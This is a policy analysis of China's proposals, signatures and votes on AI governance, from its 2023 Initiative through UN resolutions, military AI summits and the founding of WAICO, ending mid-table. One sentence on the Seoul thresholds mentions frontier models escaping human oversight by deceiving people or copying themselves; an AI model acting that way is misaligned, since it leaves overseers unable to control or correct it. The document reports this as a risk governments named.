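# China's role in multilateral and global AI governance

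## What has China proposed for the global governance of AI?

Global AI governance is the loose body of statements, standards, institutions and laws through which states try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. Most of it is only a few years old, and most of it is non-binding. China has signed texts drafted by others and, since October 2023, has also issued its own. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 (the 2023 Initiative) and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 (the 2025 Action Plan) set out most of China's position. Chinese government bodies added a white paper and two further plans in June and July 2026.

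### Legal and political terms

The effect of any of these documents depends first on its legal form. A declaration is a political statement that governments sign or endorse, often at a summit. A government that later ignores it breaks no law, though its reputation may suffer. A resolution of the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, is a recommendation, except on the UN's own budget and internal business. The Assembly adopts many resolutions by consensus, meaning that no state objected or called for a vote. Consensus does not necessarily show strong support, since a state may let a text pass without much liking it.

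A treaty creates duties under international law only for states that consent to it. Signing is usually not enough, because most treaties also require ratification, a later formal act by which a state agrees to be bound. They normally take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes international commitments on AI as soft law, the lawyers' term for non-binding texts. It adds that companies and civil society now take part in many of the talks, but states still set the agenda, negotiate the wording and decide on implementation. China's proposals rank below even a declaration, because a government can publish a proposal without any other state agreeing to it.

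Chinese officials direct much of their AI diplomacy at the Global South, a loose name for developing and emerging countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. They most often offer capacity-building, which means help with the training, computing power, data and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Chinese policy documents generally use the term "open source" instead.

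The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains, and it also appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. When an official English text uses "security" in one year and "safety" in another, the Chinese wording may not have changed.

### The 2017 plan and the ministries

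China's interest in writing global AI rules dates back to at least July 2017, when its cabinet, the State Council, issued a national strategy called the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) provides the text in English. The plan is mostly industrial policy, with the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its international passages are short and scattered. In one, the State Council says China "will actively participate in global governance of AI" and will study shared problems such as safety supervision. It also favours new international AI organisations and jointly written standards, in a paragraph about spreading Chinese AI along the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and investment. Elsewhere, it encourages Chinese firms to join or lead the drafting of international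 standards, partly to get their products into foreign markets.

China's plans therefore included both rule-making and export promotion from the beginning. The idea of an international AI organisation also appeared in writing eight years before China offered to host one.

Several government bodies share responsibility for China's proposals. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes the general statements and represents China at the UN. A vice minister of science and technology led the delegation to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also published the 2023 Initiative. Within weeks, Gao Lin, a bureau director at the regulator, proposed that China's own standards-writers use the Initiative as their guiding framework, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting.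 The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which handles economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology were responsible for the plans of July 2026. President Xi Jinping or Premier Li Qiang makes the largest announcements.

### The 2023 Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, about two weeks before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. His audience was therefore largely made up of China's development partners. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) groups it with Chinese programmes on development, security and civilisation.

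Five days later China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, sent the text to the Secretary-General. In the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang asked for it to be circulated as a General Assembly document. The UN circulated the letter and its annex under a General Assembly document number. The Assembly did not adopt the text, although the document number can give the impression that it endorsed it.

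The annex fills about two pages. Most of its clauses open with "we should", and they mix principles for states with advice to developers. The full text, published as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), contains these main positions:

- **Sovereignty.** Those who supply AI products abroad should respect the other country's sovereignty and obey its laws. China opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another state's internal affairs and "social systems".
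- **Equal rights.** Every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI.
- **No exclusive blocs.** China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. It also opposes disruption of the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures.
- **Testing by risk.** Countries should promote a system of testing and assessment that sorts AI by level of risk, with management to match each tier.
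- **Human control.** Research and development bodies should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace.
- **A UN role.** China supports discussions within the UN on setting up an international institution to govern AI.

The clause on blocs names no country, but the United States had by then restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for a year, and most readers would have recognized the reference. Taken literally, equal rights to develop AI would also be hard to reconcile with any future scheme under which only some states could build the most capable systems. The human-control clause is strongly worded, but it is addressed to developers and contains no test for whether control exists and no consequence for losing it. On the UN, China backed only discussions about an institution, a much weaker commitment than backing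 an institution with stated powers.

The Initiative also seeks to keep AI from terrorists and organised crime, and calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible with military AI. It favours a gradual approach and decisions by consensus. Consensus protects small states from having rules imposed on them, but it also allows any one participant to hold up a rule.

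### The 2025 Action Plan

The second text came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai now paired with a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), notes that the White House had released its own AI plan a few days earlier. Also on 26 July, Li Qiang proposed a new intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

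Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the plan among the "outcome documents" of the conference, which drew ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries. But the official version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), names no signatories, and attending a conference does not commit a government to what the hosts publish there.

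The preamble has six principles: AI for good and in the service of humanity, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. Thirteen actions follow. Grouped by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Actions | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Research and use | 1, 2, 3, 9 | Joint research, fewer technology barriers, AI in industry, farming, health care and education, public bodies as early users |
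| Infrastructure | 4 | Clean power, networks and data centres, a common standard for computing power, support for the Global South |
| Open source | 5 | Cross-border developer communities, shared technical documentation, safety guidelines for open-source projects |
| Data | 6 | Lawful cross-border flows, a possible global sharing platform, privacy, less bias |
| Energy | 7 | Efficiency standards for energy and water, low-power chips |
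| Standards | 8 | More work through the international standards bodies, with a larger role for industry |
| Safety | 10 | Risk assessment, tiered management, testing, emergency response |
| The UN | 11 | The UN as main channel, support for its new scientific panel and dialogue on AI |
| Capacity-building | 12 | Joint laboratories, training, shared datasets, mutual recognition of safety assessments |
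| Companies and researchers | 13 | Exchanges among firms, think tanks and governments |

Most of the actions concern development. One is devoted to safety, though others include safety measures, such as regular checks on AI in public services.

Action 10 was nevertheless the most concrete set of AI safety proposals China had put into a global text at that point. It proposes a "widely recognized safety governance framework", a system for testing and evaluating risks, and arrangements for sharing threat information and responding to emergencies. It also covers research into interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs), stricter handling of training data, and ways to trace AI services to their source to prevent misuse. Much of this would be familiar to Western AI safety researchers.

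The action does not make clear who should carry it out. Every sentence has "we" as its subject, which could mean the Chinese government, all governments, the companies or the conference. The action also does not specify which models need testing, who should run the tests, or what should happen after a bad result. Other actions are a little clearer about who should act. Action 9 is for public bodies, action 12 for "leading countries in AI", and action 13 for companies and research institutes. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, described the safety proposals as detailed but their implementation as unclear, which seems right.

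### From the first text to the second

The most obvious change in the 2025 Action Plan is its milder tone. It replaces the 2023 clause against exclusive groups and coercive measures with a mild line in action 2 about reducing and removing technology barriers. It also drops the military clause and the sentence on human control, although "controllability" remains among the principles. The UN passage is more definite, with China moving from support for talks about a possible institution in 2023 to support for the early operation of two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

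The Action Plan's omissions do not mean that China's policy changed. In November 2025, four months after the Action Plan, China resubmitted the 2023 Initiative, in Chinese, as its contribution to a UN panel on science and technology, with its clauses on blocs, military AI and human control intact (UNCTAD, *Contribution by China*, 2025). The two documents are better read together, with the Initiative as a statement of position and the Action Plan as a list of things to work on.

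The 2025 text has no more legal force than the 2023 one. Neither names parties or sets obligations and deadlines, as a treaty normally would, and neither provides a way to verify compliance, as a treaty might. The 2023 text usually uses "should" and the 2025 text "need to". Neither includes reporting duties, inspections or penalties. Neither treats frontier AI as a separate category, with stricter rules above a threshold of capability or computing power. Both recommend tiers of risk but leave others to define them.

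### The follow-ups of 2026

On 17 June 2026 the State Council Information Office issued a government white paper on world order in general. Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented it in Beijing, as reported in China Daily's *Nation outlines pathway to a more just, equitable world* (2026). Its main subject is the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2025 as a broad programme for reforming international institutions. This is separate from the 2023 Initiative on AI, despite the similar name.

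*More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), from China's State Council Information Office, has a short passage on AI. Most of it lists earlier work, including the 2023 Initiative, a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, the 2025 Action Plan and the proposal for WAICO. The rest proposes that weapon systems remain under human control at all times and that states prevent an AI arms race. These proposals return to military issues, which the 2025 Action Plan left out, and are worded more firmly than those in the 2023 Initiative.

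The passage gives no figure for AI spending, which is notable because the same chapter gives sums for other subjects. The Information Office reports more than 177 billion yuan in climate programme funding provided and mobilised for developing countries since 2016, and a biodiversity fund of 1.5 billion yuan with 31 projects. *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), an assessment by the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, found no major new financial commitments anywhere in the white paper. It linked this to slower growth in China and a turn to smaller, more targeted projects abroad.

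A month later, on 17 July, the two more specialised plans appeared at the 2026 WAIC. The NDRC and other departments jointly issued the first, the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, as Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) records. It has eight areas: data, computing power, open source, applications, talent, rules and standards, safety governance, and AI for good. The full Chinese text, carried in Yicai's *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026), takes up barely a page. Some of it is more practical than the 2025 Action Plan. The drafters propose:

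- trusted "data spaces" for moving data across borders in selected sectors
- affordable computing services for developing countries
- support for countries that want to adapt open models to local needs
- shared occupational standards and certificates for AI skills

The offer of computing services could matter a great deal to a country with no large data centres. But the plan has no budget, deadline or numerical target, so nobody can yet tell how much computing power is on offer, to whom, or at what price. *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026), by the policy research firm Trivium China, treats the plan as a to-do list for WAICO, which was founded at the same time, even though the plan never names the organisation.

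The cooperation plan contains less on safety than its predecessor, the 2025 Action Plan. Its closing sentence on open platforms and best practice repeats action 10 of the earlier plan almost word for word, but it omits the proposals for risk assessment, tiered management and a testing system. It also replaces information-sharing about AI safety risks with information-sharing about cybersecurity threats, a narrower and more familiar kind of cooperation. These differences may simply be because the NDRC is an economic planning body.

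The second plan, released the same day and covering the international governance of AI ethics, does include tiered management. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and unnamed "relevant parties" jointly guided its release, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). Under the plan, countries are to act "in light of their national conditions" on ethics across the whole life of an AI system, on sorting risks by category and tier, and on cooperation along industrial supply chains. MLex's *China unveils global AI-ethics plan with tiered-risk framework* adds that the plan has separate provisions for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and for embodied AI, such as robots. The 2023 and 2025 texts have no separate provisions for either.

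The ministry has pledged to work with international organisations to carry out the ethics plan, to focus on developing countries, and to bring technology ethics into China's schools and universities. Xinhua's summary mentions no funding, measurable targets or dates for these pledges.

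## What has China signed, sponsored or declined at AI summits and the United Nations?

China has joined nearly all of the civil AI texts open to it, with one notable gap on frontier AI, but has endorsed only the first of the three military ones. Governments have held four general AI summits since November 2023 and three on military AI since February 2023, and the UN General Assembly has passed AI resolutions since March 2024. Signatory lists and voting records show what China will accept when other governments do the drafting, beyond what it seeks in its own proposals.

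| Date | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Call to Action on military AI, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Mar 2024 | UN resolution 78/265 | Co-sponsored | Led |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | Not invited | Signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| July 2024 | UN resolution 78/311 | Led | Joined consensus |
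| Sept 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | Signed | Refused |
| Aug 2025 | UN resolution 79/325 | Joined consensus | Did not call a vote |
| Dec 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Voted against |
| Feb 2026 | Pathways to Action on military AI, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Feb 2026 | Appointment of the UN Scientific Panel | Voted for | Voted against |
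| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |

### What China accepted at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the declaration at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) singles out frontier AI, including some narrow systems that could do harm. The sources of risk it names include deliberate misuse and loss of control, which it connects to "alignment with human intent", meaning whether a system does what people want. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they affirmed a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, which is strong language for a diplomatic text.

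This went further than the 2023 Initiative, which gives frontier AI no separate treatment.

The declaration's commitments are much weaker than its description of the risks. The governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, which lets each of them decide when to act. They also agreed that any classification of AI by risk could depend on national circumstances and law, so China could keep its own system. They gave developers of frontier models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Neither China nor any other government undertook to test models itself, share results, stop a dangerous project or admit foreign inspectors. China's endorsement is useful evidence that Beijing accepts catastrophic risk from AI as a fit subject for diplomacy, but it gives little indication of what Beijing would do about that risk.

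### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain, the hosts of the next summit, split it into an online leaders' meeting on 21 May 2024 and a ministers' meeting in Seoul the next day. China was invited only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Ten countries and the EU, listed in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), adopted the leaders' texts. In the main text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), they backed national AI safety institutes and closer links between them. China did not take part in the leaders' meeting, so its absence from these two texts does not mean it refused to adopt them.

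China did attend the ministerial meeting, but it did not sign the statement. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed, agreeing for the first time to work out shared thresholds for frontier AI, the levels of capability at which a model would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. Such a model might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, or escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only China, Brazil and Ireland are missing from the list of signatories, and Ireland belongs to the EU, which signed. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms that Chinese officials took part in the safety discussions, but does not explain why China did not sign. Beijing does not appear to have published a reason either.

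China may have declined to sign because it rejects thresholds for dangerous models, but it may equally have objected to its partial invitation or to some phrase in the draft. The day before, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and fifteen other AI companies had promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models, a commitment close to the one China did not sign.

The positions reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed the final statement and the United States and Britain refused. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing told the summit that China was ready to work with others on security and share its achievements in AI, according to Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2025). The two refusals had little in common. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* quotes a British spokesperson's complaint that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance". The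 American vice president, JD Vance, used his speech to warn against excessive regulation.

China signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which gave it little reason to object. The statement is mostly about access, energy, jobs and help for developing countries, though it also mentions human rights. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to two new UN bodies that China supported, and listed that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai among the coming "milestones". In one short paragraph on safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but made no new promise about frontier models.

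China and the United States both endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with 88 other countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The declaration barely addresses AI safety, the subject of the Bletchley summit, and contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". Its passage on "secure and trusted AI" favours voluntary measures led by industry, and the rest concerns skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

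Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, used the plenary to present the 2023 Initiative and to promote China's UN resolution on capacity-building. China had also contributed to the drafting. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University sat on the working group for resilience and efficiency and submitted detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents, according to the university's Institute for AI International Governance, I-AIIG (2026). Another member of the delegation attended a side event on the science of frontier AI safety, so Chinese interest in the subject continued even though the official text no longer covered it.

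The United States, which had not endorsed the Paris statement, returned as an endorser in New Delhi. But the New Delhi text requires very little of countries that build frontier models, so its long list of endorsers is poor evidence that they agree on safety.

### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea initiated the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. China and the United States both endorsed the first text, a modest "call to action". In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries backed a more practical "blueprint", but China did not (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*). About 30 other countries also did not endorse it. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, gave no reason, and Fox News called the decision unclear.

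The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was less successful. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed the declaration at once. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsers, but neither China nor the United States was among them. The declaration sets out 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story, says China did not endorse the 2023 text either. This appears to be an error, because Lee's 2024 report for Reuters and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, both say China endorsed it.

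Li Chijiang, of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation to A Coruña. Li said that weapon systems must always remain under human control, that countries should stop pursuing absolute military advantage, and that the UN should play its "due role". Li also said that China would keep bringing AI into its armed forces. The ministry's summary, available in English in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, contains no reason for China's declining to sign.

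Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, said China did not endorse the framework because it found "responsible use" too vague and thought the framework would lock in the lead of Western militaries. Jin added that China is catching up in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it. This is a journalist's interpretation, not a government statement, but it is at least consistent with China's record of endorsing the first, vaguest text and neither of the more detailed ones that followed.

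A preference for the UN cannot fully explain those refusals, because the UN was considering much the same ideas. The Netherlands and South Korea took their work to the General Assembly in 2024 and 2025, and RSIS treats the UN resolutions as a complement to the summits. The Assembly's votes of 1 December 2025, recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, are therefore a fair test.

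The general resolution on military AI, which mainly arranged talks in Geneva, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained. China and six other countries abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution, which pointed towards "future negotiations" on a legal instrument and received 164 votes in favour.

A third resolution, which demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. China must have abstained, because it is not on the list of opponents and RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained. Yet in November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden had jointly affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

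The United States shifted more sharply. It had voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024, as *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) points out. A year later it told the committee that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". This has made China look more cooperative at the UN than its own votes on weapons suggest.

### The two resolutions of 2024

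China and the United States at first supported each other's UN resolutions on civilian AI. On 21 March 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The United States led the resolution, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July, the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. China led this resolution with more than 140 co-sponsors, and the United States supported it. Both resolutions passed by consensus and exclude military uses.

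Both texts tie AI to development and ask richer countries to help close the digital divide. The American text says more about how governments and companies should handle AI. It encourages them to look for risks and test systems before release, and calls on them to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. Natorski quotes its warning about "improper or malicious" design and use as typical of UN language on AI, which tends to pair every opportunity with a danger.

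The Chinese text is about who gets to take part. In it, the Assembly urges practical help for developing countries, a stronger voice for them in AI governance, and a central role for the UN. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. That phrase presumably stayed in because it names nobody and is hard to oppose. But it politely restates the 2023 Initiative's complaint about monopolies and coercive measures, and China can now quote it with the Assembly's authority. The text is only a recommendation, so it could not override American limits on chip sales, which stayed in place.

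In September 2024 China followed its resolution with an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan. Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented it at the UN in New York and promised ten training courses and workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. In December 2024 China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, an informal caucus of UN member states. Ten courses will not give a country a data centre or a research base, but the promise includes a number and a deadline, which China's general AI plans of 2025 and 2026 lack.

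### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created its two standing AI bodies on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and others to compare approaches. The Assembly set the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civil AI, and neither can make rules, inspect laboratories or settle disputes.

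China supported this resolution, but Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. The idea came from the Global Digital Compact, which all member states had agreed to in September 2024. China had backed the two bodies in the Paris statement and again in the 2025 Action Plan before joining the consensus in August. The resolution limits each nationality to two of the Panel's 40 seats, so neither China nor the United States can fill it with its own scientists.

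Consensus broke down over the appointments. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). China gained a good deal from this and gave up almost nothing. It sided with the majority, including most American allies, in supporting a panel that can describe the risks of Chinese models but cannot restrict the models.

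### Does China prefer the UN?

Chinese officials regularly call the UN the main channel for AI governance, and they have practical reasons to prefer it. China was left out of the leaders' session in Seoul, but it cannot be left out of the General Assembly. Developing countries hold most of the votes there, and they tend to care about access to AI, which China offers to help with. Many of them have few other forums in which to speak. Natorski finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant international work on AI governance. The Assembly's AI resolutions are also not binding, so China can vote for them without changing much at home.

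The UN is an imperfect fit for what China says it wants, because China has to accept human rights language there that it would not have chosen. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen AI governance texts and bodies by adding up each one's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. The 2023 Initiative scored +1.5, Bletchley −1, and the UN's Panel and Dialogue 0, because the UN combines development with human rights. The scores depend on the researchers' reading of founding texts, and most of the team works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but the ordering is believable.

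China has also acted outside the UN when that was useful. It endorsed the main texts of three of the four general summits, joined the other BRICS countries in a separate statement on AI governance, and dealt directly with Washington on nuclear weapons. It then founded its own organisation, WAICO, instead of asking the General Assembly to create one. The claim that China prefers the UN is reasonably accurate for civil AI, if it means that China would rather settle general principles there than in a Western-led group. The claim is a poor description of China's approach to weapons, because China has abstained at the UN as well as staying away from declarations elsewhere.

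Consensus is also becoming harder to reach at the UN. In November 2026 Russia put its own resolution on AI governance to the Assembly's economic committee, which approved it by 79 votes to 57. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, reports 47. This time the European Union objected along with the United States. Kommersant names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, but not China. The draft goes to the full Assembly in December.

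## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization, and how is it meant to work?

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organisation for civilian AI, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding treaty on 16 July 2026. By November it had 38 founding members, and China became the first of them to ratify. Unlike China's earlier AI texts, the treaty can create legal duties for the states that ratify it, although those known so far look light.

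### From industry fair to diplomatic venue

WAIC, the yearly conference where Chinese leaders proposed and launched the organisation, began in 2018 as an industry event with exhibition halls, competitions and product demonstrations, which it still has. The state was involved from the start, since the joint hosts include central government departments, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai city government. About 300,000 people attended in 2024. That year the hosts added the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, which gave visiting ministers their own programme, and Premier Li Qiang opened the combined event.

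The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), it drew official representatives from a combined total of 102 countries and international organisations. The 1,568 experts included 432 speakers from abroad and 11 winners of a Turing Award, Nobel Prize or Fields Medal. The city listed the WAICO treaty as a major outcome, alongside results in technology and industry, although it was signed the day before the conference opened.

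The arrangement suits China. Ministers who want investment or cheap computing power have reason to visit the fair, and China, as host, chooses the guests and the agenda, which it cannot do at the UN.

### From proposal to ratification

Li proposed the organisation, then still loosely defined, in his opening speech on 26 July 2025. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) describes the proposal as part of an effort to bolster "open, inclusive and equitable" AI development and governance. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* abbreviated the name to WACO and described an offer of training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. Xi Jinping took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, which Fudan University includes in its account of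 the preparations.

In June 2026 Chinese officials said they were speeding up work on the World AI Cooperation Organization. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented it as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide".

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names some of the other signatories, several of them senior. Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister who is also foreign minister. Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister who runs its AI ministry, Indonesia its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia a deputy chief of staff from the presidential office. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended, but WAICO is independent of the UN.

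More states followed within weeks of the ceremony. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July in the presence of an assistant foreign minister, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania also joined.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which decides whether China ratifies important treaties, then approved the agreement. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, published on 10 November 2026, reports that China was the first of the 38 founding members to do so and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

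The Foreign Ministry called every signatory a "founding member" from the day of signing. But 37 of the 38 had not ratified the treaty by 10 November, so it did not yet bind them. While they decide whether to ratify, the general law of treaties requires them only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

### Purpose and scope

Under the treaty, WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The treaty commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter. Its other principles include respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

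SESEC lists three priorities for the work:

- **Capacity-building**, through training, joint research, technological cooperation and exchanges on policy.
- **Matching supply with demand**, which means connecting countries that want AI with those able to provide it, and encouraging joint work on open-source software.
- **Support for the UN**, including its development goals and the Global Digital Compact.

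The second is unusual for a governance body because it would make WAICO partly a broker for AI projects. China would presumably provide most of the supply, since it is the only member whose companies build models close to the frontier.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body for post-Soviet states, describes the organization's functions in more technical terms: harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together (interoperability) and supporting open source. The organization's objectives include promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI, but none of the three functions is specific to safety. A shared testing standard could still be useful for safety if the members chose to write one.

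WAICO deals only with civilian uses of AI, as do the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. This limit keeps Chinese and Russian military systems off the agenda.

### Council, votes and powers

The treaty sets up two main organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer, so a cautious government could follow the work without joining. The Council can also create subsidiary bodies and working groups, and the working groups may end up handling much of the technical detail.

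Russia has published the text of the agreement. Anna Sytnik, who sits on the BRICS–Russia Expert Council, sets out the voting rules in *Интеллектуальное большинство* (Kommersant, 2026). Each member has one vote in the organization's Council. Members first seek consensus, and if they fail to reach it, they decide by a two-thirds majority.

With all 38 members voting, a proposal would need 26 votes, so any 13 members could block it. The African members, who number at least 13, could do so on their own. China would have no veto under this rule and could lose a vote, which is a real concession from a host. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded, votes depend mostly on capital, and China's share of about 26 per cent lets it block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority.

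Some members have more influence than others, even though their votes are equal. Sytnik calls the Council egalitarian in appearance but points out that a minority of states controls the models, computing power, data and standards. A small member that depends on Chinese computing services may hesitate to vote against Beijing, and the two-thirds rule does not address this.

The Council's reported powers cover only the organisation itself. None of the accounts from the Foreign Ministry, SESEC and the RCC mentions a power to inspect an AI laboratory, order a change in a member's law, or penalise a state that ignores a decision. Governments usually spell out such powers in a treaty, as they did for chemical weapons inspections, and a summary would be unlikely to omit them. The Council can probably recommend a common standard but not compel a member to use it at home. If so, WAICO could not impose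 checks on Chinese developers unless Beijing agreed.

Those three accounts also leave out how members will fund the organisation, how a state can withdraw, and how many ratifications will bring the treaty into force. Funding may matter most, because if China provides most of the money, it could have more say over which projects go ahead than its single vote suggests. Substantial dues, however, might put off the poorer countries WAICO wants to help. The organisation could begin within months if the treaty requires five ratifications, but it might take years if the treaty requires twenty, since many members will need approval from their parliaments.

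### Who has joined and who has not

SESEC's list covers 37 of the 38 members and counts Russia as part of Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
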